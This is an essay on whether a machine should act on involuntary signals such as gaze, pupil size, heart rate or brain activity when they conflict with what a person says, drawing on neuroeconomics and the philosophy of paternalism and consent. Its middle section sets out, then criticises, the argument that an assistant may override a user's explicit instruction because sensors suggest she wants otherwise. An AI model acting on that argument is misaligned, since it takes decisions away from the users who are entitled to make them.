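# Whether involuntary signals should override what people say they prefer

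## What involuntary signals are and how they can contradict a person's words

An involuntary signal is a measurable bodily or behavioural response that a person does not produce in order to communicate. Examples include widening pupils, sweating palms, changes in heart rate, and where the eyes settle. Market researchers have recorded such responses since the 1960s, partly in the hope of learning what people want without relying on what they say. Cheap sensors in watches, headsets and cars now measure them outside the laboratory. This raises the practical question of whether a machine should go by a person's body or their words when the two seem to conflict.

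Suppose a woman wearing smart glasses tells the assistant in them to order the salad for lunch. Before she answered, her gaze rested on the cake in the display case, her pupils widened, and she took four seconds over a question she usually answers in one.

"The salad, please" is her stated preference, which means what a person says they want, value, accept or refuse. If she had tapped the cake on a menu, that would have been a choice, meaning a deliberate selection among options, and she would have contradicted her words on purpose. Her gaze, pupils and delay are different because she did not offer them as an answer to anything.

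The evidential weight of a diner's involuntary signals is how much they should change the assistant's belief about what she wants. Authority is the right to decide what she is served, and it does not automatically go to whoever has the best evidence. A waiter who has served her for ten years may predict her order better than she can, but he still brings what she asks for. Even if the assistant knows she would enjoy the cake, a separate argument is needed to show that it should order the cake.

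### The signals and the sensors

An eye tracker measures gaze, the direction in which the eyes point, by shining infrared light at the eye and working out the direction from the reflection off the cornea. Modern trackers take up to 1,000 readings a second, according to *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of bodily measures in consumer research (Bell, Vogt and colleagues, 2018). Gaze is among the easiest of these signals to control. People can choose where to look, but they seldom monitor where they are looking, and a sudden noise or movement will draw their eyes regardless. They can also attend to something without looking at it, which an eye tracker cannot detect.

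Many eye trackers also measure pupil size. The pupil ranges from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, and most of that range has nothing to do with desire. As Mathôt (2018), in *Pupillometry*, explains, pupils shrink in bright light and when the eyes focus on something near, and they widen with arousal or mental effort. The widening is small next to the response to light, and it is much the same whether the thing that caused it is pleasant or unpleasant. (So if the cake sits in a dim corner, that alone might account for the woman's pupils.)

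People can't widen their pupils just by deciding to, though imagining something exciting may do it. Training can also give them a little control over pupil size. In *Pupil-based arousal self-regulation* (Imhof, Raschle and colleagues, 2026), 23 volunteers tried mental strategies over three sessions while watching live feedback on their pupil size. They got better at shrinking their pupils but not at enlarging them.

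Hospitals measure heart rate in beats per minute, using electrodes that detect the heart's electrical activity. Watches usually shine light into the skin and measure how much comes back, which varies as blood pulses through. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (Jamieson, Chico and colleagues, 2025) compares eight brands of watch, band and ring, all of which take a reading every second during exercise. The heart speeds up with arousal but slows briefly when something new catches a person's attention, so either change can accompany interest. People can raise their heart rate indirectly, for example by climbing stairs, but they can't set it at will.

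Skin conductance is how easily a small current passes across the skin, usually measured on the palm or fingers. It rises with sweat. The sweat glands are controlled by the branch of the nervous system that handles fight or flight, but not by the opposing branch, which also acts on the heart and pupils. Bell and colleagues therefore rate skin conductance among the most useful measures of arousal, and one largely outside a person's control. It also responds to caffeine, room temperature and medication. *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* points out that skin conductance does not distinguish good arousal from bad, which is an important limitation for anyone using it to infer preferences.

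Facial expression seems to fill that gap, since smiles and frowns differ. Researchers film the face and code its movements by hand or with software, or they place electrodes over the muscles that frown and smile, which detect contractions too slight to see. But people often make expressions deliberately. The paper *The portrait of Dorian Gray* describes separate nerve pathways for spontaneous and posed smiles. Observers may not be able to tell the two apart reliably. *Expression Authenticity* cites recent work that found the visible differences subtle and inconsistent. Facial analysis also detects some feelings better than others. In one experiment that Bell and colleagues describe, researchers secretly filmed people tasting orange juice, and the analysis picked up dislike but not liking.

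Response time is how long a person takes to answer a question or choose between two options, and it can be measured with just a clock. A slow answer often means the choice was close. The drift-diffusion model describes this mathematically by treating a choice as the build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. Response time is only partly involuntary, because people can delay their answers on purpose.

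The woman's signals could mean that she wants the cake, that she wants it but is trying to resist it, or that she is wondering whether it contains nuts. *Tracking Self-Control* cites ample evidence that pupils widen during effortful self-control, so a craving and the effort to overrule it can look the same on the sensor. The three readings don't show which explanation is right. Even if she did crave the cake, she also decided against it, and "what she wants" could mean either the craving or the decision.

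### What her words do

"She said she wanted the salad" can describe several different acts, and a bodily signal is relevant to each in a different way.

She might be reporting a state when she says "I feel like something light." That report could be false because she is fooling herself, being polite, or not paying much attention to her appetite. An involuntary signal is then ordinary evidence about her state, and a good enough signal could in principle show that the report is wrong.

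She might be giving an instruction, such as "Order the salad." An instruction is neither true nor false. Her pupils might be evidence that the order will disappoint her or that she misspoke, but they cannot show that she did not give it. Anyone who wants to act against the instruction must explain why her later enjoyment or present craving should count for more than her instruction.

Or she might be refusing something: "No dessert, and don't put one on my card." Refusing and consenting change what other people may do. Without her consent, the assistant may not charge her for cake, and her refusal counts even if it is unwise or insincere. If she declines a slice while longing for it, she has still declined it. A refusal can lose its force, for instance when the person cannot understand the decision, but wanting the thing doesn't obviously have that effect.

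Ordinary sentences do several things at once. Someone who says "I want the salad" is both describing an appetite and placing an order. Even if an AI assistant had very strong evidence that the description was wrong, that evidence would only be about the person's appetite, and the order would still stand. Signals that contradict a person's words seem forceful largely because we treat everything the person says as a report.

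### What a system can do with a contrary signal

The assistant's possible responses cover a similar range. The mildest is to revise its estimate of the chance that she would enjoy cake, say from one in ten to four in ten. It still orders the salad, and she notices nothing.

It can also change a default or a suggestion. Next time, cake appears higher on the list, or the assistant asks whether she would like anything sweet afterwards. She can easily ignore this, and what she says still determines what she gets.

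The assistant can also order the cake. An override means acting against a person's words or choice because of a signal, not just privately suspecting that she would like cake. Only this last step is an override in the full sense, and it is the step that most needs defending.

The borders between these steps are less clear than this suggests. If the assistant puts cake in her basket by default, she can take it out, but if she is in a hurry, she gets the cake. If she told the assistant last month to stop showing her desserts, even a suggestion goes against an explicit instruction. And if she has refused to let the glasses track her eyes, even the mildest step can be unacceptable, because she objected to the tracking itself.

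Driver-monitoring systems in cars are a real but mild example of acting on involuntary signals despite what a person says. Since 7 July 2026, all new passenger cars and vans in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Manufacturers can choose the technology, but most of these systems use a camera to follow the driver's eyes, gaze and head position, according to CTIF, the international fire-service association. When a driver looks away, the system must warn them within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds at 20 to 49 km/h, as Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* reports. The car warns drivers even if they insist they were watching the road, but it leaves the steering to them. The stakes are also higher than in a choice of lunch, because a driver's mistake could kill somebody else.

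### Why machines raise the question

People have always read each other's faces, and a tactful host who notices a guest eyeing the cake will offer a slice. Whether such signals should override what people say has become a more pressing question because a growing number of machines are designed to infer what people want, and people's deliberate input provides little evidence.

Only 1 to 3 per cent of chatbot users ever press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to figures cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, and asking users for more ratings can annoy them. Choices also provide limited information, since picking A over B shows which one a person prefers but very little about how strongly, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out. The time the person takes to choose adds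 some information about strength, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this costs essentially nothing to collect and does not interrupt anyone.

Chang and colleagues tested how much mouse and gaze data help predict which chatbot answer a person prefers. They recruited online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choosing. With the workers' consent, the website recorded each person's mouse position, and their gaze as estimated from a webcam, about ten times a second. When two answers appeared side by side, the workers marked which they preferred. A model that saw only the text predicted the preferred answer 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised that to 64 per cent. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, apparently because people have to scroll through long answers; gaze data helped mainly with short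 ones.

That is a real gain, but the model is still wrong on more than a third of the comparisons. More importantly, the experiment treated whatever the worker said they preferred as the correct answer. If the worker's eyes pointed to one answer and the worker marked the other, that counted as the model's mistake. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) also checked its predictions against what people reported. How often their eyes jumped between two pictures predicted, with 66 per cent accuracy, how confident they said they were. Results like these support using signals when people have not stated a preference, but they cannot show that the signals are right when the two disagree, because the researchers treated people's statements as correct.

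Sensors that can pick up involuntary signals are becoming more common. For *Beyond neural data* (2024), Magee, Ienca and Farahany read the privacy policies of seventeen makers of brain-sensing devices, headsets and fitness trackers. Every brain-sensing and fitness company collected data from which someone could infer mental states, at least in some circumstances. Five of the six headset makers either did the same or had policies worded loosely enough to allow it. One of them, HTC, listed "to understand you and your preferences" among its purposes.

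Glasses with a talking assistant are now an ordinary consumer product. Google opened pre-orders in November 2026 for a range with a camera and its Gemini assistant (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). Geeky Gadgets' *5 AI Smart Glasses Launching Soon* lists one model with built-in eye tracking and another that tracks heart rate. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a Meta design for a device that would transcribe what a person says and also analyse their tone, pace, pauses and breathing. The same recording would then contain the person's words and any vocal signals that contradicted them.

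Unlike the tactful host, a machine with such data can also keep measuring a person's response while it acts, adjusting what it shows them until the response changes as its operator wants. Engineers call this a closed loop.

There are four broad views on what a system should do when a person's involuntary signals conflict with their words. The first is that it may sometimes act on the signals against what the person says. The second is that it may use the signals to help guess what the person wants, but should follow what the person says. A third, more modest view is that a conflicting signal should only ever prompt a question, and the person's answer should be final. Some people hold a fourth view, that the system should not use the signals at all, to protect mental privacy, which is a person's control over whether others can learn their thoughts, feelings and inclinations.

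## The view that signals should sometimes win

People who would let a signal override a person's words usually do so in the name of giving people what they want. They regard words as an imperfect means to that end. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. A system that serves someone should give her what she wants, or what is good for her.
2. What she says is only evidence of what that is.
3. Her involuntary signals are sometimes better evidence.
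4. So when they are, the system should act on the signals, even against her words.

On this view, an assistant's job is to help the user, so if the diner in smart glasses asks for salad but would be happier with cake, an assistant that orders the salad has failed her.

Colin Camerer, a founder of neuroeconomics (the study of how the brain makes economic decisions), has sketched one of the fullest versions of the argument. Economists usually assume that what people choose reveals what they prefer. Camerer (2006), in *Wanting, Liking, and Learning*, points out that this assumption can explain a small child swallowing poison only by saying that the child thought it was safe or preferred to die. He traces the assumption to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who adopted it for convenience, and only for choices that people repeat often enough to correct their mistakes. Most people don't plan enough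 weddings, for example, to meet that condition.

If how strongly people want something can differ from how much they enjoy it, an outsider could in principle choose better for them than they do for themselves. Most of Camerer's suggestions are mild, such as a quiz on compound interest before someone gets a credit card. The strongest is to measure how much people like each option and then force them to take the one they liked most. He also mentions that paediatricians already use a scale that turns a child's facial expressions into a pain score, because letting the child choose a dose of painkiller would be a bad idea.

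Camerer says he is not an eager paternalist. A paternalist substitutes their own judgement for another person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is that person's to decide. He calls the scientific basis for any practical policy of this kind "flimsy" and warns that special interests could capture such a policy. Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had been similarly cautious in *Neuroeconomics: How Neuroscience Can Inform Economics* (2005), arguing that if choices don't reveal what people enjoy, economists need another way to measure enjoyment that avoids oppressive paternalism.

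### People who hide what they want

When people knowingly say something false, their involuntary signals may be more accurate than their words. In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer describes an experiment he ran with Joseph Wang and Michael Spezio in which one player knew a secret fact and sent another player a message about it. The further the message was from the truth, the wider the sender's pupils grew, and pupil and gaze data together helped the researchers infer the truth from the message. Camerer considers pupil size more reliable than people's own reports of how hard or exciting they found something.

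But the players were hiding a fact. When someone hides a desire, the concealment is itself evidence that she doesn't want anyone to act on it. Suppose a shivering guest insists that she is warm enough because she knows her host can't afford the heating. The shivering gives the host excellent evidence that she is cold, but she knows she is cold and would rather stay that way than cost him money.

People who can't admit a wish even to themselves are a better case for overriding what they say they prefer, since they haven't weighed the wish against anything. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives an example in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Emily has always believed she should take a PhD in chemistry. Once she starts, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, and the things that make her feel this way are good reasons to think the program is wrong for her. She drops out, believing she is being irrational,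 but Arpaly thinks she is being more rational than if she had stayed.

### Huckleberry Finn's feelings

Arpaly's best-known example is moral. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a white boy helping Jim escape slavery by raft. Huck sincerely believes that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting for runaways, he finds he can't do it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, and afterwards reproaches himself for being weak.

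The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had earlier treated the scene as a contest between a bad morality and Huck's natural sympathy. Arpaly gives Huck more credit. By travelling and talking with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself. Huck has never put this into words, and it conflicts with what adults taught him, but it is why he can't hand Jim over. His reluctance is therefore a response to what makes betraying Jim wrong, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise for acting on it.

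This supports the claim that feelings can be better evidence than words. If someone had asked Huck what he ought to do, or even what he meant to do, his answer would have been worse than his feelings. But it doesn't show that other people should override what someone says, because Huck and Emily both acted for themselves. Emily's feelings led her to change her mind about staying in the course, whereas an override would mean someone else withdrawing her because of her heart rate.

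A sensor might also have picked up the wrong feeling. Earlier in the same chapter, Huck goes "trembly and feverish" at the thought that Jim is nearly free, because he feels guilty for helping him. A machine that treated this arousal as Huck's true wish could have sent Jim back to slavery.

Feelings aren't always a better guide than principles, either. Someone may sincerely believe in racial equality and still feel his heart race when a black man sits down next to him. In his case, the principle is the better guide. An observer can tell him apart from Huck only by knowing what each feeling responds to and whether that is a good reason to act, and can't learn either from the strength of the reaction.

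### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

The most striking evidence for this view comes from brain scans, which smart glasses cannot yet perform. In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Emily Falk, Elliot Berkman and Matthew Lieberman showed about 30 smokers the ads from three television campaigns for a quit-smoking phone line while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains as a proxy for brain activity. The smokers also judged how effective each campaign would be. The researchers then compared the number of calls to the line in the month before each campaign with the number in the month after.

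Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, correctly ranked the three campaigns in order of effectiveness. The smokers themselves ranked the most effective campaign last. Falk and her colleagues had chosen the brain region in advance, based on earlier work on who changes their behaviour after seeing a message, rather than searching the brain for a match. Still, three campaigns have only six possible orders, so a method with no predictive power would get the order right one time in six.

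Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson used many more items in *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017). They scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to give money to projects from a crowdfunding website, then waited several weeks to see which projects reached their targets online. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small brain region involved in anticipating rewards, forecast which projects would succeed, but the volunteers' decisions did not. A second study found the same pattern.

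In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Lester Tong and Knutson examined why this might happen. The accuracy of forecasts based on the volunteers' choices depended on how closely the volunteers resembled the wider market, while forecasts based on their brain activity remained accurate even when the resemblance was poor. The researchers' explanation is that people share an early emotional reaction to a product or project, then add their own considerations before deciding.

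That explanation supports using brain activity to forecast what a crowd will buy, but it weakens the case for overriding an individual's stated preference. In the 2017 study, activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what each volunteer would choose, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast the market. If the explanation is right, that activity forecasts the market well because it leaves out whatever is peculiar to the person in the scanner. Suppose a volunteer feels excited about a film project but declines to fund it because she has already given to two others this month. Her excitement may help predict whether strangers will fund the film, but her refusal is still the better guide to whether she wants to fund it.

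A test of the argument for override would have to examine people individually. Knutson and others came closer to this in 2007, when they scanned people deciding whether to buy consumer goods. Camerer reports that brain activity helped predict purchases beyond what people had said they preferred, though only modestly. Harrison and Ross (2010), in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, complain that the experiment involved just 26 people. Even a much larger gain in prediction would have left the same gap as in the chatbot study by Chang and colleagues, because an experiment that treats purchases as the correct answer can't show that anyone chose wrongly.

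### Can a brain scan show that a choice was a mistake?

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer think it can't. Their essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which began circulating in 2005, is the best-known attack on neuroeconomics. Pesendorfer summarizes its two main arguments in *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides. One is that brain data cannot refute economic models, because the models make no assumptions about the brain. An economist can study how many people will stop buying cake if the price doubles and leave the study of their neurons to others.

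The other argument bears directly on whether signals should override stated preferences. Economists define a person's welfare by what she chooses, and no experiment can disprove a definition. Someone can propose a different definition, but Gul and Pesendorfer say neuroeconomists haven't supplied one.

Camerer replies that these critics of neuroeconomics have mostly just defined economics to exclude brain data. He compares them to astronomers who refuse to launch a space probe because probes aren't astronomy. He also disputes their claim that neuroeconomists had no example of using a brain scan to infer a number that describes how someone chooses. He and his colleagues had measured how strongly people avoid bets with unknown odds, and found that people who avoided them less had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Extending the trend to someone with no activity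 there gave a predicted score of 0.85. Patients with damage to that region then scored 0.82, based on their choices.

Camerer has the stronger case on whether the data are useful. Even Harrison and Ross, who are sceptical of much brain-scan research, call the ban on looking inside the skull "a mere prejudice" as a general principle. Choices also leave out too much. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on perfectly rational people. Experiments and surveys by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky suggest that choices mismeasure welfare, because what people prefer depends on which options they have. But they also found that reports of happiness and satisfaction don't fully capture welfare, so they combine the two.

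The question of mistakes is harder. Gul and Pesendorfer discuss American tourists in London who look left before crossing, as they would at home, and step in front of a car coming from the right. The tourists obviously don't want to be hit, so Gul and Pesendorfer say that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming may be unavailable to them, as if a constraint ruled it out. Camerer finds this strained, since nothing stops a tourist from turning his head. He would rather call it a mistake, of the kind people make when they act out of habit before they work out the right answer. In experiments, such mistakes become rarer with practice and more common when people are also thinking about something else.

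Camerer's description is surely the more natural one, and it can help predict who will step out at the wrong moment. But we can tell without a brain scan that stepping in front of the car was a mistake, because the tourist wants to reach the other side alive and would say so if asked. Camerer more or less accepts this when he says that we should preferably rely on a person's own choices to judge that they chose wrongly. So Gul and Pesendorfer are wrong to exclude the data, but they are right that a measurement can't show a choice to be mistaken until someone has said what would count as choosing correctly.

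### Which signal counts

B. Douglas Bernheim, an economist more hopeful about neuroeconomics than Gul and Pesendorfer, has taken the same point furthest. In *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (2008), he observes that researchers count a type of brain activity as pleasure only because people report pleasure while it happens, or keep choosing things that produce it. So the evidence that the signal means pleasure comes from the same reports and choices it is supposed to overrule.

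He also states the difficulty formally, writing E for a person's circumstances, s for her brain signals, u for her true well-being and h for her report of it. Her circumstances produce the signals, so s = S(E). Her well-being may depend on both, so u = V(s, E), and her report may depend on all three, so h = R(u, s, E). A researcher can observe the circumstances, the report and at least some of the signals, but never u. Whatever the researcher assumes about how well-being varies with circumstances, some choice of V and R will make that assumption fit the data.

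The same problem arises with cheaper sensors, such as cameras. If a diner smiles while eating her cake but says she regrets ordering it, she may be happier than she admits, or she may be smiling out of politeness to the waiter. Filming more diners won't settle which is true without an assumption about how smiles and reports relate to well-being. Bernheim considers several assumptions that would settle the question for brain data and finds none tenable.

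Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have argued that brain evidence can help decide between a person's conflicting choices by showing which of them she made while misreading the facts. But if someone always picks A over B, however the options are offered, and a neural measure points clearly to B, Bernheim would let her choice stand and assume that the measure had missed something that mattered to her.

Anyone who wants to overrule the diner needs a theory of welfare, an account of what makes a life go better for the person living it. Different theories favour different signals. If welfare is pleasure, her expression while she eats matters more than her widening pupils before the meal, and someone still has to decide how a minute of pleasure compares with an evening of regret. If welfare is getting what she wants on reflection, her considered decision to skip dessert may be the best evidence, and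 her pupils may show only how hard that decision was. If welfare includes running her own life, bringing her the cake makes her worse off in one respect, even if she enjoys it.

Bernheim gives a reason to doubt that any brain reading could capture all of welfare. He imagines an authority that exploits everyone while secretly connecting them to a machine that produces the brain activity of a delightful life. Nearly everybody finds this horrible, although every sensor reading would indicate that things were going well. In *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, Zhu (2025) similarly concludes that, for policy, brain data can support a claim about welfare only through a well-tested model of what the signal measures and an openly defended standard of welfare.

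### From better evidence to authority

Even if someone successfully defended a theory of welfare, and a sensor tracked welfare in that sense better than the diner's words did, the argument for override would still need a premise that its supporters seldom state: whoever has the best evidence of what a person wants may act on that evidence against her word.

Few people outside the laboratory hold this view. A waiter who can predict a regular's order still brings what she asks for. A woman who can see in her brother's face that he would be happier if he left his job still can't send in his resignation.

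Camerer's examples are persuasive partly because they don't depend on the missing premise. In each, the authority to decide comes from something other than the evidence. Doctors may set a child's dose of painkillers by reading her face, but a small child never had authority over the dose. He also mentions a wine expert, who chooses a bottle for the whole table because the other diners let him.

A determined supporter of override could accept that people's words matter only because following them usually makes their lives go better, and that a sensor should therefore override them whenever it would do better still. This position is consistent, but it would also let the sister resign on her brother's behalf if she were reliable enough. Camerer doesn't go that far. He says that limited paternalism might someday be justified "subject to a reasonable consensus of scientists, lawyers, and citizens",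 a condition that requires more than scientific evidence.

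## The view that a person's words should win

People who side with a person's words often start from the idea that people know their own minds. In the classic statement of this idea, *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have. When society overrules them, it has to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false or, even if true, misapplied. Mill concluded that others may advise an adult, even insistently, but he is the final judge of what concerns only himself.

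Mill's claim about knowledge compares the person with whoever else might judge for her, so it could stop being true. In 1859 the others would have been the diner's family, her neighbours and Parliament, none of whom could measure her pupils. If a pair of glasses tracked her eyes for a year and then predicted how she would feel after lunch better than she could, this part of Mill's argument would be a reason to trust the glasses over her. Current systems seem a long way from that. The model that Chang and colleagues built was wrong more than a third of the time about preferences that people were happy to state. Still, this is a weak defence of her words, because it depends on the sensors not improving.

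Some of Mill's other points are stronger. He thought that a person has far more at stake in her own life than anyone else does, whereas the company behind an assistant may profit from selling cake. He also warned that outsiders judge a person by general presumptions, and a machine does the same. It learns what widening pupils usually mean from other people, or from the diner's past lunches, and applies that to today, when she may be saving room for her mother's birthday dinner. These are good reasons for caution, but an honest company with a very accurate sensor could answer both, so the case for following her words needs an argument that works even when the machine is right.

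### Bob's feeding tube

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a patient named Bob who is in hospital after a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the operation to insert it carries small risks and large benefits, but he refuses because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone agrees that the doctor must not operate, even if she thinks Bob is making a mistake. He asks how she should arrive at that conclusion.

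Suppose she considers that the tube would keep Bob alive, but also that he very much doesn't want it, and that having his wishes followed is part of what is good for him. She finds his refusal decisive, and tells him she has decided that he shouldn't have surgery, because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he wants it, but he is still entitled to be annoyed, since the decision wasn't hers to make.

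Groll says that this doctor treats Bob's will as substantially decisive, meaning that it is one consideration about what is good for him and happens to outweigh the others. He thinks she should treat it as structurally decisive. Bob's refusal would then settle what she does by excluding questions about his good from her deliberation instead of outweighing them.

The idea comes partly from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Ann has to decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment tonight, even though it has no bearing on whether the investment is good.

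Bob's doctor has no business weighing Bob's wishes against his other interests, but such weighing is sometimes right. Groll's other patient, Carl, needs the same tube and also refuses it, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and benefits, and believes his doctor is conspiring against him. He has never been able to make decisions like this one, so somebody else has to make it, and that person should weigh Carl's wishes against his other interests. They may still end up doing as Carl wishes, perhaps because forcing the operation on him would hurt him more than the tube would help.

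An assistant that ordered the salad because it calculated that the diner's words outweighed the signal from her pupils would be in the same position as Bob's doctor. The diner would get her salad only as long as the calculation favoured her words, and a better sensor could change the result.

Groll also explains why better evidence doesn't override an instruction. An expert's word is a reason to believe something only as far as the other evidence allows. It makes no sense to tell someone, "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it," but it does make sense to say, "I know your order will do no good, but you gave it, so I have a reason to follow it." The argument for override depends on the premise that whoever has the best evidence may act on it. That premise treats the diner's order as if it were expert testimony about her appetite, which a better expert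 could correct.

### What is wrong with knowing better

Groll's distinction describes Bob's authority but doesn't yet explain why he should have it, or what a well-meaning person does wrong by ignoring it.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin holds that a paternalist puts their own judgement in place of someone else's. On her definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in full in *Paternalism and Rights*, this happens when one person takes over a matter that another legitimately controls, on the grounds that their own judgement about it is better. It doesn't require force or even interference. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, recounts Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because the friend asks for help too often and would gain confidence by building it alone. The friend is still free to do what he likes with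 his planks, but Shiffrin thinks the refusal intrudes on his agency and insults him.

One problem with the charge of insult is that the supposedly insulting judgment may be correct. If a sensor predicts the diner's enjoyment better than she does, it seems odd that noticing this would wrong her. The philosopher David Enoch has pressed this point against several accounts of paternalism. He argues that if the evidence supports a belief about how someone will behave, it's hard to see what could be morally objectionable about holding it.

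Enoch therefore thinks the wrong lies in acting on the belief. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) describes Enoch's example, which comes from Jonathan Quong. A friend asks to borrow money, and you are sure he will spend it to his own detriment, perhaps on drugs. It is fine to believe this, and you may well be right. But you act wrongly if you refuse for that reason and dismiss his question, "What's it to you what I do with this money?" His autonomy is what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, in this case a reason not to refuse him for his own good.

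Enoch's version suits sensors best because it doesn't require anyone to dispute the reading. The assistant may believe the diner would enjoy the cake, as long as it doesn't order the cake on that basis.

In his later paper, Groll develops a similar thought into a right. He proposes that others may act solely or mainly for a competent adult's good only with that adult's authorisation. He tests this on Rob, whose friend Fatima is losing her hearing because she won't wear earplugs at concerts. When she wants to take Rob's car to another concert, he hides his keys. Although Fatima has no right to the car, Groll thinks Rob wrongs her by managing her hearing without her permission. A company that owns the glasses and the software is in much the same position as Rob. Its property rights entitle it to refuse many requests, but they don't put it in charge of its customers' welfare.

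Another pair of Groll's cases shows how much the attitude of the person acting matters. Eleanor, who owns a large company, surveys her employees about banning trans fats from the cafeteria. They unanimously oppose the ban, but she introduces it anyway, purely for their good. Zella owns a similar company, and her employees petition her for the same ban because it would be good for them. She agrees and introduces it. Both owners adopt the same policy to benefit their staff, but only Eleanor is acting to correct judgement she considers unsound. Overriding someone because of an involuntary signal always resembles Eleanor's policy, since it happens only when the signal and the person's words disagree.

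Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, treats paternalism as a powerful objection to an act, but one that a large enough benefit might outweigh. He adds that paternalistic acts differ in how much they interfere with a person's thinking. Someone who wants a friend to spend less could insist that he not buy her a birthday present, or could disable the pop-up advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. Cholbi considers the second more objectionable, even though it might do more good. An assistant that rearranges a menu according to a diner's pupils is closer to the second, because it alters her options before she starts choosing.

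### Making up one's mind

The defence of words so far is compatible with the sensor being right about what the diner wants. But Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge suggests that the diner often has not yet formed a preference for the sensor to detect.

*Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about themselves. A theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", is about an existing state of mind, and a person answers it by discovering what that state is. A person answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding.

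Moran's main example is belief. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the clouds rather than examining her own mind for signs of a belief. She answers a question about herself by answering one about the world, which Moran calls transparency. He calls an answer reached this way an avowal. She doesn't need evidence about herself to make it, because she is making up her mind as she considers the reasons. Her authority over the answer comes from being the one who makes up her mind.

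When a waiter asks "What would you like?", the diner often hasn't decided yet. She reads the menu, remembers that she had pasta last night, and concludes that she wants the salad. If her pupils widened at the cake, they did so while she was still deciding, so she had no finished preference for cake that her answer could misreport. Similarly, even a perfect recording of jurors leaning towards acquittal during deliberation wouldn't show that their guilty verdict was really an acquittal.

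Giving her the readings wouldn't help either. Suppose the glasses showed the diner her pupil size and indicated a strong craving for cake. She might learn something true, but she would still have to decide whether to go along with the craving. Some of Moran's critics have asked what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself, a question he takes up in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*. There needn't be anything wrong with it as a source of information, but it only lets her predict what she will order, and the waiter needs her to choose.

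This argument doesn't cover everything people say about what they want. Webber (2016) objects in *Knowing One's Own Desires* that Moran's model can apply to desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. That seems right about cravings. People don't find out they are hungry by considering the merits of food. A diner who says she isn't hungry is describing her appetite, which she takes into account when deciding whether to eat, and she could be mistaken about it.

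Moran himself accepts that people sometimes have to look at the evidence about themselves. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. If someone asks the gambler whether he will gamble tonight, his "no" expresses a decision. It would be evasive of him to ignore the resolutions he has broken before, but also to treat a relapse as something to forecast, since whether he gambles is up to him. If his heart races as he walks past the casino, he should take the warning seriously and perhaps go home by another street, but his racing heart doesn't show that he has decided to go in.

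### Is consent a state of mind?

The conflict is most serious in cases of consent and refusal, because these determine what other people may do to someone. Van Oosterum explains that the philosopher Jonathan Parry regards consent as an exercise of a moral power, the ability to change what is permissible. For example, a person who agrees to sex permits what would otherwise violate her body.

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to use this power. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander hold that consent is a state of mind, so a person can consent without telling anyone. For Hurd that state is a kind of intention, and for Alexander it is roughly a decision to drop one's objection. Others, including Tom Dougherty, think consent has to be communicated by words or by behaviour meant to express it. A third group requires both the state of mind and the communication.

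Suppose a woman says no to sex while her body shows signs of arousal. If consent must be communicated, she has not consented. She did not produce the arousal to tell anyone anything, so it can't express agreement or cancel her spoken refusal. A theory that requires both communication and a mental state of agreement gives the same answer.

On the mental theory, the state of mind that matters is willingness, which is different from arousal or desire. Someone can want sex and still be unwilling to have it because she is married, doesn't trust the man, or has to get up early. Laboratory studies have also found that bodily arousal can occur without desire. A signal could reveal a state of mind, but a sensor would have to detect willingness itself, and her "no" is very strong evidence that she isn't willing.

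That leaves the rare person who is privately willing but says no. Someone who thinks consent is purely mental may have to accept that she has consented. They can add that a partner who goes ahead is still badly at fault, because he had no right to risk her being unwilling. This answer protects her in practice, but it is awkward. Consent is partly meant to let people know what they may do to each other, and they can hardly learn of a permission that contradicts everything she has said.

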